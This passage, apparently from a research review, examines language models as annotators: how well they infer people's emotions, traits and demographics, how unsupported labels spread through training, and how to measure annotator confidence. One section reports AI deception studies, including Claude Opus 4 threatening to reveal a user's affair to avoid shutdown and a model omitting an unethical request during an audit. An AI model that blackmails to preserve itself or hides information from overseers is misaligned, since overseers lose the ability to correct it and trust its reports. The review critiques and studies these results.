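| People who shared the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models scored higher than both groups of people, but only because they found more of the emotions that authors had reported. Their precision was no better, and on average the author had not chosen about 62% of the emotions they assigned. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race barely helped.

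Everyone did well on explicit posts, such as those containing "happy" or "thank you", but badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. In many other mismatches, the author chose "neutral" for a post that seemed emotional.

These scores probably exaggerate the gap, because the 28 categories overlap and an annotator who picks "joy" where the author picked "excitement" is counted as wrong. Li and colleagues also asked authors which emotions their posts expressed, which is not quite the same as asking what they had felt.

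El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, used spoken monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They scored models with a concordance coefficient, which works like a correlation but also falls when ratings are consistently too high or too low. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, working from the transcripts, scored 0.34 on how positive the speaker felt and 0.04 on how excited or calm. Human observers of the same recordings scored about the same on the first (0.35) and lower on the second (−0.18). The lack of audio doesn't explain the model's low score on excitement, since a model trained on audio scored only 0.03.

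gpt-oss-20B's score on positive feeling varied widely around the average. It reached 0.8 when the speaker was talking about something of great personal significance and was close to zero when the topic mattered little. This suggests that some texts contain good evidence of how a person feels. But gpt-oss-20B had also rated the significance of each monologue, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors.

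Results for personality are similarly modest. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which the traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. Piastra and Catellani found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 using other texts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a stronger result from Wang, in which GPT-4's predictions of people's questionnaire answers showed strong validity against their own answers.

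*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* also cites a study that reports an R² above 0.89, but for the different task of predicting how personality scales correlate with one another. A model can learn that anxious people tend to be less outgoing without being able to tell whether a given post's author is anxious.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people rated an AI system's inferences about themselves. They rated 48.8% as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. These figures may overstate the system's accuracy, because people saw each inference before judging it, and Schroeder and colleagues found that people readily accept labels they have already seen.

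### Facts that models infer well

Models do much better with facts such as location, age and occupation, and this is the best evidence for letting them infer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three guesses. When one commenter complained about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", GPT-4 answered Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

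However, the reference labels in this study were also inferences. The researchers inferred the attributes from the profiles, with access to forum names and, for hard cases, a search engine. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human guesses about the Reddit users, which could have been wrong.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard, the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had declared in the tags beside their usernames. Khan and colleagues first removed comments that disclosed either one directly. With GPT-4o, a method from Staab and colleagues still got 92.1% right, though it failed on seven users with very long histories. Khan and colleagues' own system, which traces each inference to particular posts, got 84.6%.

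The scoring was lenient because an age range counted as correct if it contained the declared age. The models also had about 450 comments per person, far more than an annotator usually gets. Even so, these results show that models do not merely make things up when they go beyond explicit statements.

### Why accuracy on average does not ground a label

The hook-turn comment doesn't establish that its author lives in Melbourne, since it could all be true of someone who commutes from another town. The label "waits for a hook turn on the way to work" is grounded in the comment, but "lives in Melbourne" is inferred, though probably true.

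An average also hides differences between labels. Suppose that a model labels 60 authors from clear statements with 98% accuracy and 40 from faint cues with 65% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 85%

but about a third of the labels in the second group are wrong. Unless the dataset records which labels came from faint cues, users will trust all of them equally.

Khan and colleagues tested how much correct inferences depend on particular passages. Their system cited posts in support of each answer, and a judge model rated the cited posts as supportive for 69.4% of the correct inferences about the Reddit users. Given only the cited posts, GPT-4o inferred the right answer 51.9% of the time. For 30 users, they deleted the cited posts and ran the system again, and 73.3% of its correct answers stayed the same. They suggest that other posts repeated the same cues. The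 model could also have guessed from what is typical of Reddit users, without any evidence from the person.

Two members of the research team also judged whether sets of posts supported an inference, without knowing whether the system had cited each set or the researchers had picked it at random. They accepted 85% of the cited sets and 33% of the random ones. Some random sets may contain real evidence, but people who already know the proposed answer may also find support for it too easily.

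An inference can be useful if the dataset records it as a guess. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt, adapted from Staab and colleagues, that describes the task as a "guessing game" and requests three guesses. This suits privacy research because a stalker can act on a good guess.

Probabilities are also useful for estimating totals. If each of 1,000 posters has a 70% chance of living in Melbourne, the best estimate is that 700 do, but a dataset that records only each poster's most likely city will count all 1,000 as living there. The estimate depends on the probabilities being accurate, and it doesn't justify treating any one poster as a resident.

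### What self-reports can get wrong

A self-report is evidence of whether a label is true, not of whether the text supports it. The label "depressed" would still go beyond the choir post even if the post's author later confirmed it. An annotator who labels a furious message "expresses anger" has not overreached just because its author reports feeling calm.

People also misremember, and Li and colleagues' participants labelled posts that were up to a year old. The timing of a report may matter even over much shorter periods. In the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues used, speakers rated their feelings immediately, and observers' ratings of positive feeling matched theirs at 0.35. In a second dataset, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and the match was 0.78. This may be because people who watch themselves on video judge partly as observers do, but the second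 dataset also consisted of acted conversations, which could explain the difference too.

Some people conceal what they feel or answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and others lack insight into themselves. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) cites work by Vazire on which traits other people judge better than the person does. When a model's annotation differs from a questionnaire result, the questionnaire may therefore be wrong.

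But random error in the questionnaire can explain only a little of the gap. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.33 would rise to about 0.39 (0.33 / √0.7) with error-free scores. Concealment and poor insight are harder to correct for because they are not random. Li and colleagues kept some author labels that looked spurious because nobody else could verify what the authors had felt. Recorded facts are usually safer to check against, although some, such as a declared age, go out of date.

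### Deceptive intentions in AI transcripts

Some labels can't be checked against a trustworthy self-report. Researchers who want to detect deception by AI systems need transcripts labelled "deceptive" or "honest". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. The label is therefore a claim about what the system believes and is trying to do. Asking the system can't verify that claim, because a deceptive system could lie in its answer.

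Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that researchers attribute such intentions too readily. They compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, observers took it as evidence of real language. Later analysis of another chimp's sessions showed that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unwarranted talk of what models want or understand.

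One of their examples clearly illustrates possible overreach. A model playing an assistant at a fictional electric car company wrote positive comments about the company on request. During a supposed audit, it was asked to report any unethical requests and did not mention this one. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but they inferred the intention to deceive from the omission in the transcript. The model may not have classed the request as unethical.

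Transformer's news article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collects replies from researchers in the field. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research objected to being grouped with weaker work. Greenblatt's 2024 study compared a model's behaviour with and without the information that refusing requests would lead to retraining, and Summerfield and colleagues had themselves credited it with a strong control.

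Aengus Lynch defended an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Lynch's team had deliberately closed off the harmless alternatives, but Lynch argued that the model could always have accepted being replaced. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a search for dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model intended, because a model following the cues of a contrived story would produce the same transcript.

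Smith and colleagues offer a better defence of the vocabulary. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. On this view, experiments can test a claim like "the model is trying to hide the trade". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires. But if a model plays one character consistently, predictions about that character are useful whatever produces it.

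Accepting the vocabulary doesn't make the labels reliable. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack examples they can label with confidence. In one test, a user says that the right answer to a biology question will help them build a weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. The test would count a wrong answer as deception if the model can normally answer the question. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong letter but then told the user that it had done so on purpose, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive.

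Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the closest thing to a self-report. Smith and colleagues consider a deception label generally unambiguous when that reasoning states an intent to deceive. But a dataset built on this rule would mark all unstated deception as honest. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism may not show where the goal came from, since training, the prompt or the surrounding software could have supplied it.

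Experiments can replace some of the missing testimony. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a learned habit rather than an attempt to mislead. Researchers can likewise change what a model has been told about its listener and see whether its false statement changes too. An annotator with only the finished transcript can't run this test. They can record that the model contradicted itself, but labelling it "tried to deceive" would still be an inference.

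## What happens when models are trained on the labels

A doubtful label in a dataset misdescribes one text, but a model trained on the dataset can repeat the mistake on every similar text it processes. The people who use that model may never see the original labels. How much of an annotator's overreach survives training depends on how the labels are used in training and whether the errors follow a pattern.

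### How labels enter training

The simplest way to train a model on labels is to use each one as a classifier's target, the answer that training pushes the classifier to give for a text. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, trained small classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels for TikTok comments. If GPT-5.2 marked a sarcastic comment as hostile, training pushed the classifier to call it hostile too.

Labels can also determine which texts a model is trained on. To build English and French language models, *Gaperon* (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to rate the quality of 500,000 documents, then trained a small classifier on the ratings and ran it over about 7.5 billion web documents, or some 15,000 for each document Llama rated. From the English part, it selected the documents rated "high", which contained 1.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and then narrowed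 the selection further.

The ratings are not part of the finished model's training data, so a mistake in them shows up only as missing text. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a similar filter for Hindi, with scores for toxicity as well as educational value. If an annotator read hostility into the slang of one region, a filter like this would discard text from that region, and nobody could tell why from the remaining text.

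The third route is a preference or reward signal. A judge model compares two responses or scores one, and training makes the student more likely to produce responses the judge rates higher. A judge that wrongly labels ordinary questions about medicines as showing malicious intent could teach a chatbot to refuse them.

In the documented cases, a judge passes on a trait of its own, which is slightly different from passing on inferential overreach. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), biased judges transmitted behavioural traits to a neutral student through their preferences alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect when the student learns only from a judge's scores for the student's outputs.

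Even labels for an unrelated task can pass on a trait of the model that produced them. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a visual preference for a particular animal produced numerical labels for another task, and a student trained on them from the same base model acquired part of the preference. The student's wording also moved towards the labeller's. With the animal names removed, the student's wording was closer to the labeller's than a control student's was on 168 examples, less close on 71, and tied on 95. Such labels could all be grounded, so comparing each one with its text would not reveal the problem.

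### What a student learns from the labels

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy. If the student gave probability *p* to the label in the dataset, its penalty for that text is −log *p*. Suppose that the annotator labels a share *q* of some kind of text "depressed" and the rest "not depressed". A student that gives "depressed" a probability of *p* for all such texts has an average penalty of

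−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression is zero when *q*/*p* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which means *p* = *q*. The student therefore does best by reproducing the annotator's label frequencies for each kind of text it can distinguish, whether or not the text supports the labels.

Systematic errors are more dangerous in training than random ones, because a student model can generalise an error only if something in the text predicts it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of an annotator that always misclassifies certain topics. A student trained on those labels can learn the mistake as a rule about those topics.

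### Two hundred wrong labels

In an invented example, an annotator labels 1,000 posts "depressed", "not depressed" or "cannot determine". In 400 posts the writers describe their depression, and in another 400 they make clear that they are well. The other 200 are silent texts, whose writers mention only that they cancelled a gym membership, so the valid label is "cannot determine". The annotator gets 200 of the 1,000 labels wrong.

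Suppose first that the errors are random, with a fifth of the labels in each group wrong and split evenly between the two other labels. Of the 200 silent posts, 160 are still labelled "cannot determine", 20 "depressed" and 20 "not depressed". A student that learns these frequencies gives "cannot determine" a probability of 80% and always chooses it. It also chooses the correct label in the other two groups, so it is right on all new posts of these kinds, although its annotator was right on only 80%.

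Now suppose that all 200 wrong labels are on the silent posts and each is "depressed". The student learns to label everyone who cancels a gym membership as depressed. Collecting 10,000 posts instead of 1,000 would only give it more examples of the same mistake.

The developers then test each student on another 1,000 posts. If the same annotator labels these posts, it makes the same kinds of error there.

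| | Errors at random | Errors all on silent texts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's labels that are valid | 80% | 80% |
| Student's labels that are valid | 100% | 80% |
| Student's score on the annotator's test labels | 80% | 100% |

The test ranks the faulty student above the sound one, because the sound student loses a point wherever the annotator made a random error, while the faulty student agrees with the annotator about every gym membership. Only independent labels for the posts that don't mention gym membership would reveal the faulty student's errors.

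Real students do worse than the one in the middle column, because they have limited data, confuse one kind of text with another and sometimes memorise individual errors. Real annotators also rarely overreach on every silent text. When they overreach on only some, training can remove the overreach or extend it to all of them, depending on which label is more common. If this annotator had marked a random 30% of the gym posts "depressed" and the rest "cannot determine", the student would still choose "cannot determine" for all of them. At 60%, it would choose "depressed" for all of them.

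A student model can learn a labeling pattern that affects only a minority of texts if it can tell which texts trigger it. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that labels from 19 models shifted with cues such as names and dialect. A student can detect the dialect as well as the annotator can, so it could learn the shift as a rule for speakers of that dialect, even if they wrote only a small part of the data. The paper also warns that comparing a small sample of labels with human ones is unlikely to reveal such effects.

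### Experiments with deliberate errors

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested the difference by deliberately adding errors to a training set. They trained Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Another language model had written the 2,818 training messages and their labels. In some runs, Khan and Misri replaced a share of the labels with other options at random. In another, they replaced them with the option most easily confused with the right one, so that questions about logging in, for example, were labelled as questions about passwords.

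| Errors added to the training labels | Accuracy on 1,065 new messages |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, to the most confusable option | 79.4% |

At the same rate of 20%, the patterned errors lowered performance by 7.4 points and the random ones by 3.4. Twice as many random errors lowered it only slightly more than the patterned errors did. A much simpler classifier, which counts words and short strings of letters, also lost more points to the patterned errors (10.1) than to the random ones (6.9).

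Each of Laya's results with added errors comes from a single training run, and the messages were all synthetic. Khan and Misri also used the test messages to work out which options were easiest to confuse, which may have made the patterned errors more harmful. But the test was mild in one respect, because only a fifth of the labels in each category were wrong, so the right label was always the most common, unlike in the gym example.

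The errors that language models make unprompted may look more like the patterned ones. When Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test messages, it disagreed with the original labels on only 3.5% of them. In about half of its disagreements over named options, it chose the confusable partner. Their original data had already passed a check in which a model answered each question without seeing the intended label, and only examples with matching answers were kept. They point out that such a check cannot remove an error made in both passes.

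Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, compared random and systematic label errors. Student models learned to identify which of nine relations links two things in a sentence, from training data in which about half of the labels were wrong. They scored 65.1% on a correctly labelled test set when the errors were random, and 41.0% when the errors always pointed to one particular wrong relation.

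The label frequencies explain most of that gap. When half the labels are wrong at random, each of the eight wrong relations gets about 6% of the labels, so the right one is still by far the most common. When all the errors name the same wrong relation, it and the right one each get 50% of the labels, which gives the student no basis for choosing between them.

Labels from Llama-3-70B, which were also about half wrong, produced a score of 51.6%, between the other two. Ye and colleagues found that Llama's mistakes reflected relationships between the categories, and that other models made similar mistakes. So a real annotator's errors do more harm than their number alone would suggest, but less than errors in the worst pattern would.

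The student models often scored slightly higher than their annotators. With five annotators that had received no worked examples, the student scored higher in four cases, by two to eight points. Training probably averaged out some of the annotators' scattered mistakes and kept the consistent ones.

### Lower accuracy and unstable students

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) compared students trained on human labels with students trained on labels from two small Qwen models. They used four datasets and trained every student five times. They then tried two remedies on the labels from the larger, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first replaced the model's lowest-confidence labels with human ones. The second, an ensemble, prompted the model repeatedly with different worked examples and used human labels wherever its answer changed.

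The table gives each student's average accuracy and, in brackets, the share of its predictions that stayed the same in all five runs.

| Dataset | Human labels | Qwen labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% (90%) | 93.0% (87%) | 93.3% (89%) | 93.5% (95%) |
| Product categories | 96.3% (95%) | 92.7% (69%) | 91.8% (77%) | 95.1% (96%) |
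| Party manifestos | 83.6% (82%) | 71.5% (30%) | 71.1% (53%) | 81.6% (82%) |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% (89%) | 83.9% (77%) | 81.6% (56%) | 89.2% (77%) |

Qwen's labels did little harm on film reviews, which usually make clear whether the writer liked the film. They lowered performance by 12 points on manifestos, where the annotator has to judge a political stance. The instability on manifestos is just as serious, since seven in ten texts got a different prediction in at least one of the five runs. A researcher who trained only one student model would have had partly arbitrary results.

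Accuracy understates the damage to rare categories. On the tweets, macro F1, which gives every category the same weight, fell from 75.2 to 56.5. Lu and Smith found that Qwen and its student models did badly on minority classes. "Cannot determine" could easily be a minority class in an annotation project, especially if the models abstain less often than people would. In the tutoring study, Cohn and colleagues found that models abstained about half as often as the researchers did.

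Lu and Smith also found that accuracy levelled off early as they added more of Qwen's labels. They explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + E[KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)]

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *P* is the true label probabilities for each text, *P*ₛ is the annotator's and *P̂* is the student's. Labeling more texts shrinks the second part of the formula by bringing the student closer to the annotator, but it doesn't change the first part. Because the formula compares probabilities, even random errors make the first part greater than zero. In the gym example, the student that gave the right label a probability of only 80% would be underconfident but would still choose correctly.

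Replacing uncertain labels lowered average accuracy on three of the four datasets, even though it put correct human labels into the training data. The ensemble, by contrast, recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy. Lu and Smith summarize their findings more pessimistically and say that neither remedy made the students stable, but their results show the ensemble restoring stability on every dataset except the tweets. Some of the ensemble's gain may come from the number of labels it replaced, and repeated questioning reduces the saving that led people to use a model.

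Both remedies rely on signs of uncertainty. An annotator that confidently marks every cancelled gym membership as depression, whatever examples it receives, would show none, so its labels would go into training unchanged.

### Omissions and inventions

For overreach, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Named entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text and assigning each a type, such as person, place or organisation in news, or disease and chemical in medical abstracts. It offers some evidence because an annotator can either miss something in the text or mark something that isn't there.

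In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained student models on language models' labels for four datasets and tested them against correct labels. The students' F1 scores were within about three points of those of the language models that labeled their training data. On OntoNotes, for example, the language model scored 66.2 and its student 65.5, while a student trained on clean labels scored 82.0.

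They then had the annotators label the test texts and checked whether each of the students' errors fell where the annotator had also erred.

| Student's error | Share that fell where the annotator had erred |
|---|---|
| Missed an entity | 78.9% |
| Invented an entity | 63.4% |
| Gave the wrong type | 55.1% |
| Marked only part of the name, or too much | 81.1% |

The student's omissions coincided with the annotator's errors more often than its inventions did, and more than a third of its inventions occurred where the annotator had been right. These figures complicate the expectation that the annotator's inventions would spread most because each one gives the student a positive example of something false.

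But the figures are shares of the student's errors, and they don't show what share of the annotator's errors the student inherited. Suppose a student misses 100 entities, 79 of them where the annotator also missed one. If the annotator missed 400, the student repeated only about 20% of its omissions. Suppose the student also invents 100 entities, 63 of them where the annotator did, and the annotator invented only 70. The student then repeated 90% of the inventions. With these made-up totals, the student inherits a much larger share of the annotator's inventions than of its omissions, although the table shows a lower figure for invention.

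Some of the overlap would occur even without inheritance, because a sentence that is hard for the annotator is often hard for the student too. The analysis doesn't include a student trained on clean labels, which would show how much overlap occurs without inheritance. Entity recognition is also only a rough guide to overreach about people, since a name is easier for a student to check against the text than a motive.

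In another experiment, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct labels to find every wrong one and excluded those from training. The student did almost as well as one trained on clean data. The damage came from the wrong labels themselves, so finding them in an audit before training would help considerably. But the study's practical method, which ignores suspicious labels without access to the correct ones, improved average F1 by only 0.8 to 2.0 points.

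That method worked best when it targeted the annotator's most common kind of error, and which kind was most common depended partly on the prompt. On a Wikipedia dataset, inventions made up 32.0% of one model's errors with one prompt and 64.3% with another. Developers who change the prompt may therefore change which fault their student model learns, even if the overall score barely changes.

### Bias that grows over several rounds

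Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied how social bias passes from a model's output into later training. They had Llama-3.1-8B write professional biographies, mixed these with real ones so that generated text made up 5% to 50% of the data, and trained the same model on the mixture. In most conditions, they prompted the model for some form of gender bias.

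In every mixture, the model became better at identifying the profession in men's biographies and worse at identifying it in women's. A shortage of women in the generated text doesn't seem to be the reason, because Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions when the prompt did not mention gender.

The effect grew when Li and colleagues repeated the process, each time mixing equal amounts of real and generated text. With each round, the model recommended higher salaries for men and lower salaries for women. Its accuracy in identifying professions eventually declined for both. An annotation project could run a similar risk if each student model annotated the data for the next round.

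A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. Li and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier fairness training had made it more sensitive to gender, and that the new data reinforced this tendency. The direction of a bias in one model does not reliably predict what another will learn.

These experiments used text that the models had written, whereas an annotator labels text written by people. They show that a model's assumptions about groups can persist through training and build up, but they don't measure how often wrong labels on human-written posts have that effect.

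### Training on several candidate labels

When an annotator must choose one label, its uncertainty is lost. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might apply, then trained a small student model on the lists. On a dataset of questions sorted by what they ask about, such as a person or a place, GPT-3.5's single answer was right 71% of the time, while its lists, which averaged 1.7 labels, contained the right answer 89% of the time.

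The student starts by giving all the candidate labels for a text equal weight. At each later step, it replaces those weights with its own current probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 across the candidates. If the candidates are "place" and "thing" and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. This works because networks tend to learn broad patterns before exceptions, so the label that fits many similar texts gradually gains the most weight.

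| Training labels | Accuracy on question types | Accuracy on banking queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's single labels | 81.0% | 72.4% |
| Candidates, equal weights throughout | 82.5% | 71.4% |
| Candidates, full refinement | 87.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels | 97.8% | 93.3% |

Training on the lists alone helped slightly on one task and hurt slightly on the other. Nearly all the improvement came from the refinement, which also discards or relabels texts when the student assigns their candidates a low probability. Even with refinement, the student performed much worse on these two tasks than one trained on human labels, although it came close on two of the other four.

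Ye and colleagues also train on candidates, but take them from the labels of similar texts. On the relation task, this raised the score of students trained on Llama-3-70B's labels from 51.6% to 64.3%. On a task of sorting news posts into 20 topics, the gain was only about 1.5 points.

Both methods have the same weakness in handling overreach. Xia and colleagues require at least one candidate for every text, so the annotator can express doubt about which label applies but not about whether any does. For the choir post, it might list "depressed" and "anxious", and the refinement would choose one. A codebook could add "cannot determine" to the possible candidates, but Xia and colleagues didn't test this. Borrowing labels from similar texts wouldn't help either if the annotator had made the same assumption about all of them.

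### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested what a student model learns from an annotator model's unsupported labels for traits or intentions. Wang and Song measured the occupations and ages that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied from memory, and Gao and colleagues reported models that inferred intentions a sentence did not support, but neither group trained a student on those labels.

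The training experiments suggest that different kinds of overreach would spread differently. A small student model that has seen "Sheryl Crow" labelled as an entertainer may memorise that pair, but this would not help it label another celebrity unless it already had information about that person. Inferring depression from abandoned hobbies should spread more easily, because the cue is in the text and applies to any author. This prediction follows from how student models learn, but nobody has tested it.

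A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could train two student models on the same posts, one with an annotator's original labels and the other with those labels changed to "cannot determine" wherever a post gives no evidence about the trait. They would then test both models on new texts that also lack this evidence, written so that the valid label is known in advance. If the first model assigned traits more often than the second over several training runs, the unsupported labels would be the cause.

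## How well annotator models' confidence matches their accuracy

Some remedies for bad training labels, including those that Lu and Smith tried, depend on signs that the annotator model is uncertain. To recheck low-confidence labels before training, a developer needs a confidence score that is lower for wrong labels than for right ones. The developer also has to decide whether "wrong" means false or unsupported by the text, because the same score can perform very well by one standard and very badly by the other.

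### Four ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 with each label. This works with any model, but asking can change the labels. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. Asking for confidence raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. The reported confidence also depends on how the tweets are presented. When the models received the same tweets in batches of six, their confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 points on average.

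Models also seem to be more confident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave an answer higher confidence when it was presented as their own than as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user and reached 60% when they were attributed to the model.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking the model how confident it is. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, so if the permitted labels are "yes" and "no", researchers can read how much probability each receives. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that this method has a theoretical advantage because it doesn't rely on the model to describe its own uncertainty.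 *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones substantially better. But *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that these probabilities match accuracy well mainly in structured tasks such as multiple-choice questions, and much less well in free writing.

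The main obstacle to checking whether annotator models' confidence matches their accuracy is access to token probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models through commercial services, and none of the services returned usable probabilities.

Repeated sampling needs no special access. If a researcher runs the same prompt ten times and nine runs give the same label, confidence is 90%. This measures stability, and a model can repeatedly give the same wrong label. In the tweet study, Reiter and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between different but equally reasonable task designs, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators.

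The last method compares different models instead of repeated runs of the same model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on texts from 14 political science papers. The models disagreed much more on texts that the human coders also disagreed on, so disagreement is a useful sign of a difficult text or a vague codebook. Agreement is less informative because models can make the same mistake, as they did in the tutoring study.

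### Calibration and ranking

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups labels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are correct:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share correct in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of labels in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared distance between each label's confidence *c* and its outcome *y*, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't:

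Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Lower is better for both. In the invented example below, two annotators give the same ten labels, seven of them correct, but state different levels of confidence.

| Posts | Correct labels | Confidence of annotator A | Confidence of annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six clear posts | 6 of 6 | 70% | 90% |
| Four vague posts | 1 of 4 | 70% | 60% |

Annotator A has an ECE of zero, because it always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. For annotator B, the ECE is

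0.6 × |0.9 − 1.0| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.25| = 0.20

The Brier scores rank the two in the opposite order. A's is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21, while B's is (6 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.13. B does better because it is more confident about the clear posts, even though neither of its confidence levels matches its accuracy.

A separate measure of ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half. This is 50% for A, the same as chance, and 93% for B. Someone with time to recheck four labels would find all three of B's errors by starting with the least confident labels, but only 1.2 of A's errors on average. A's calibration would still be useful for estimating how many of the ten labels are right.

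ECE also depends on how the labels are binned. If all ten of B's labels fell into one wide bin, with an average confidence of 78%, its ECE would drop from 0.20 to 0.08 without any change in its answers.

Annotator A's pattern can occur in real models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and stated 64% confidence on average, so it was almost perfectly calibrated on average. But across all versions of the matching test, its confidence had no detectable correlation with whether it was right.

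### Two meanings of "correct"

These formulas work with any definition of a correct label. In Wang and Song's silent-text experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna assigned celebrities 359 labels that the texts did not support, and 354 of those labels were true. Wang and Song didn't ask Luna for its confidence in these labels, so suppose that it had stated 95% for each.

| Definition of a correct label | Share correct | Assumed confidence | ECE | Brier score |
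|---|---|---|---|---|
| True of the celebrity | 98.6% | 95% | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Supported by the text | 0% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Luna would look well calibrated, or even slightly underconfident, if its labels were scored against real-world facts, but it would be 95 points overconfident if they were scored against the text. Calibrating it against Wikidata would raise its confidence to 98.6% and make that confidence a worse indicator of whether the text supports the label.

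The second row is extreme because it includes only unsupported labels. In a whole dataset, the problem could go unnoticed. If the text supported 19 of every 20 labels and the annotator stated 95% confidence for all of them, its ECE against textual support would be zero, even though it would be wrong about every silent text. Calibration on silent texts therefore needs a separate check.

Reiter and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy under several definitions of "correct". The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 to 0.10 when "correct" meant matching another run of the same model. When it meant matching the human majority, the ECE rose to 0.16 for offensive language and 0.11 for hate speech, and it was higher still when it meant matching a single annotator. A report that a model is "well calibrated"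 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the researchers counted as correct.

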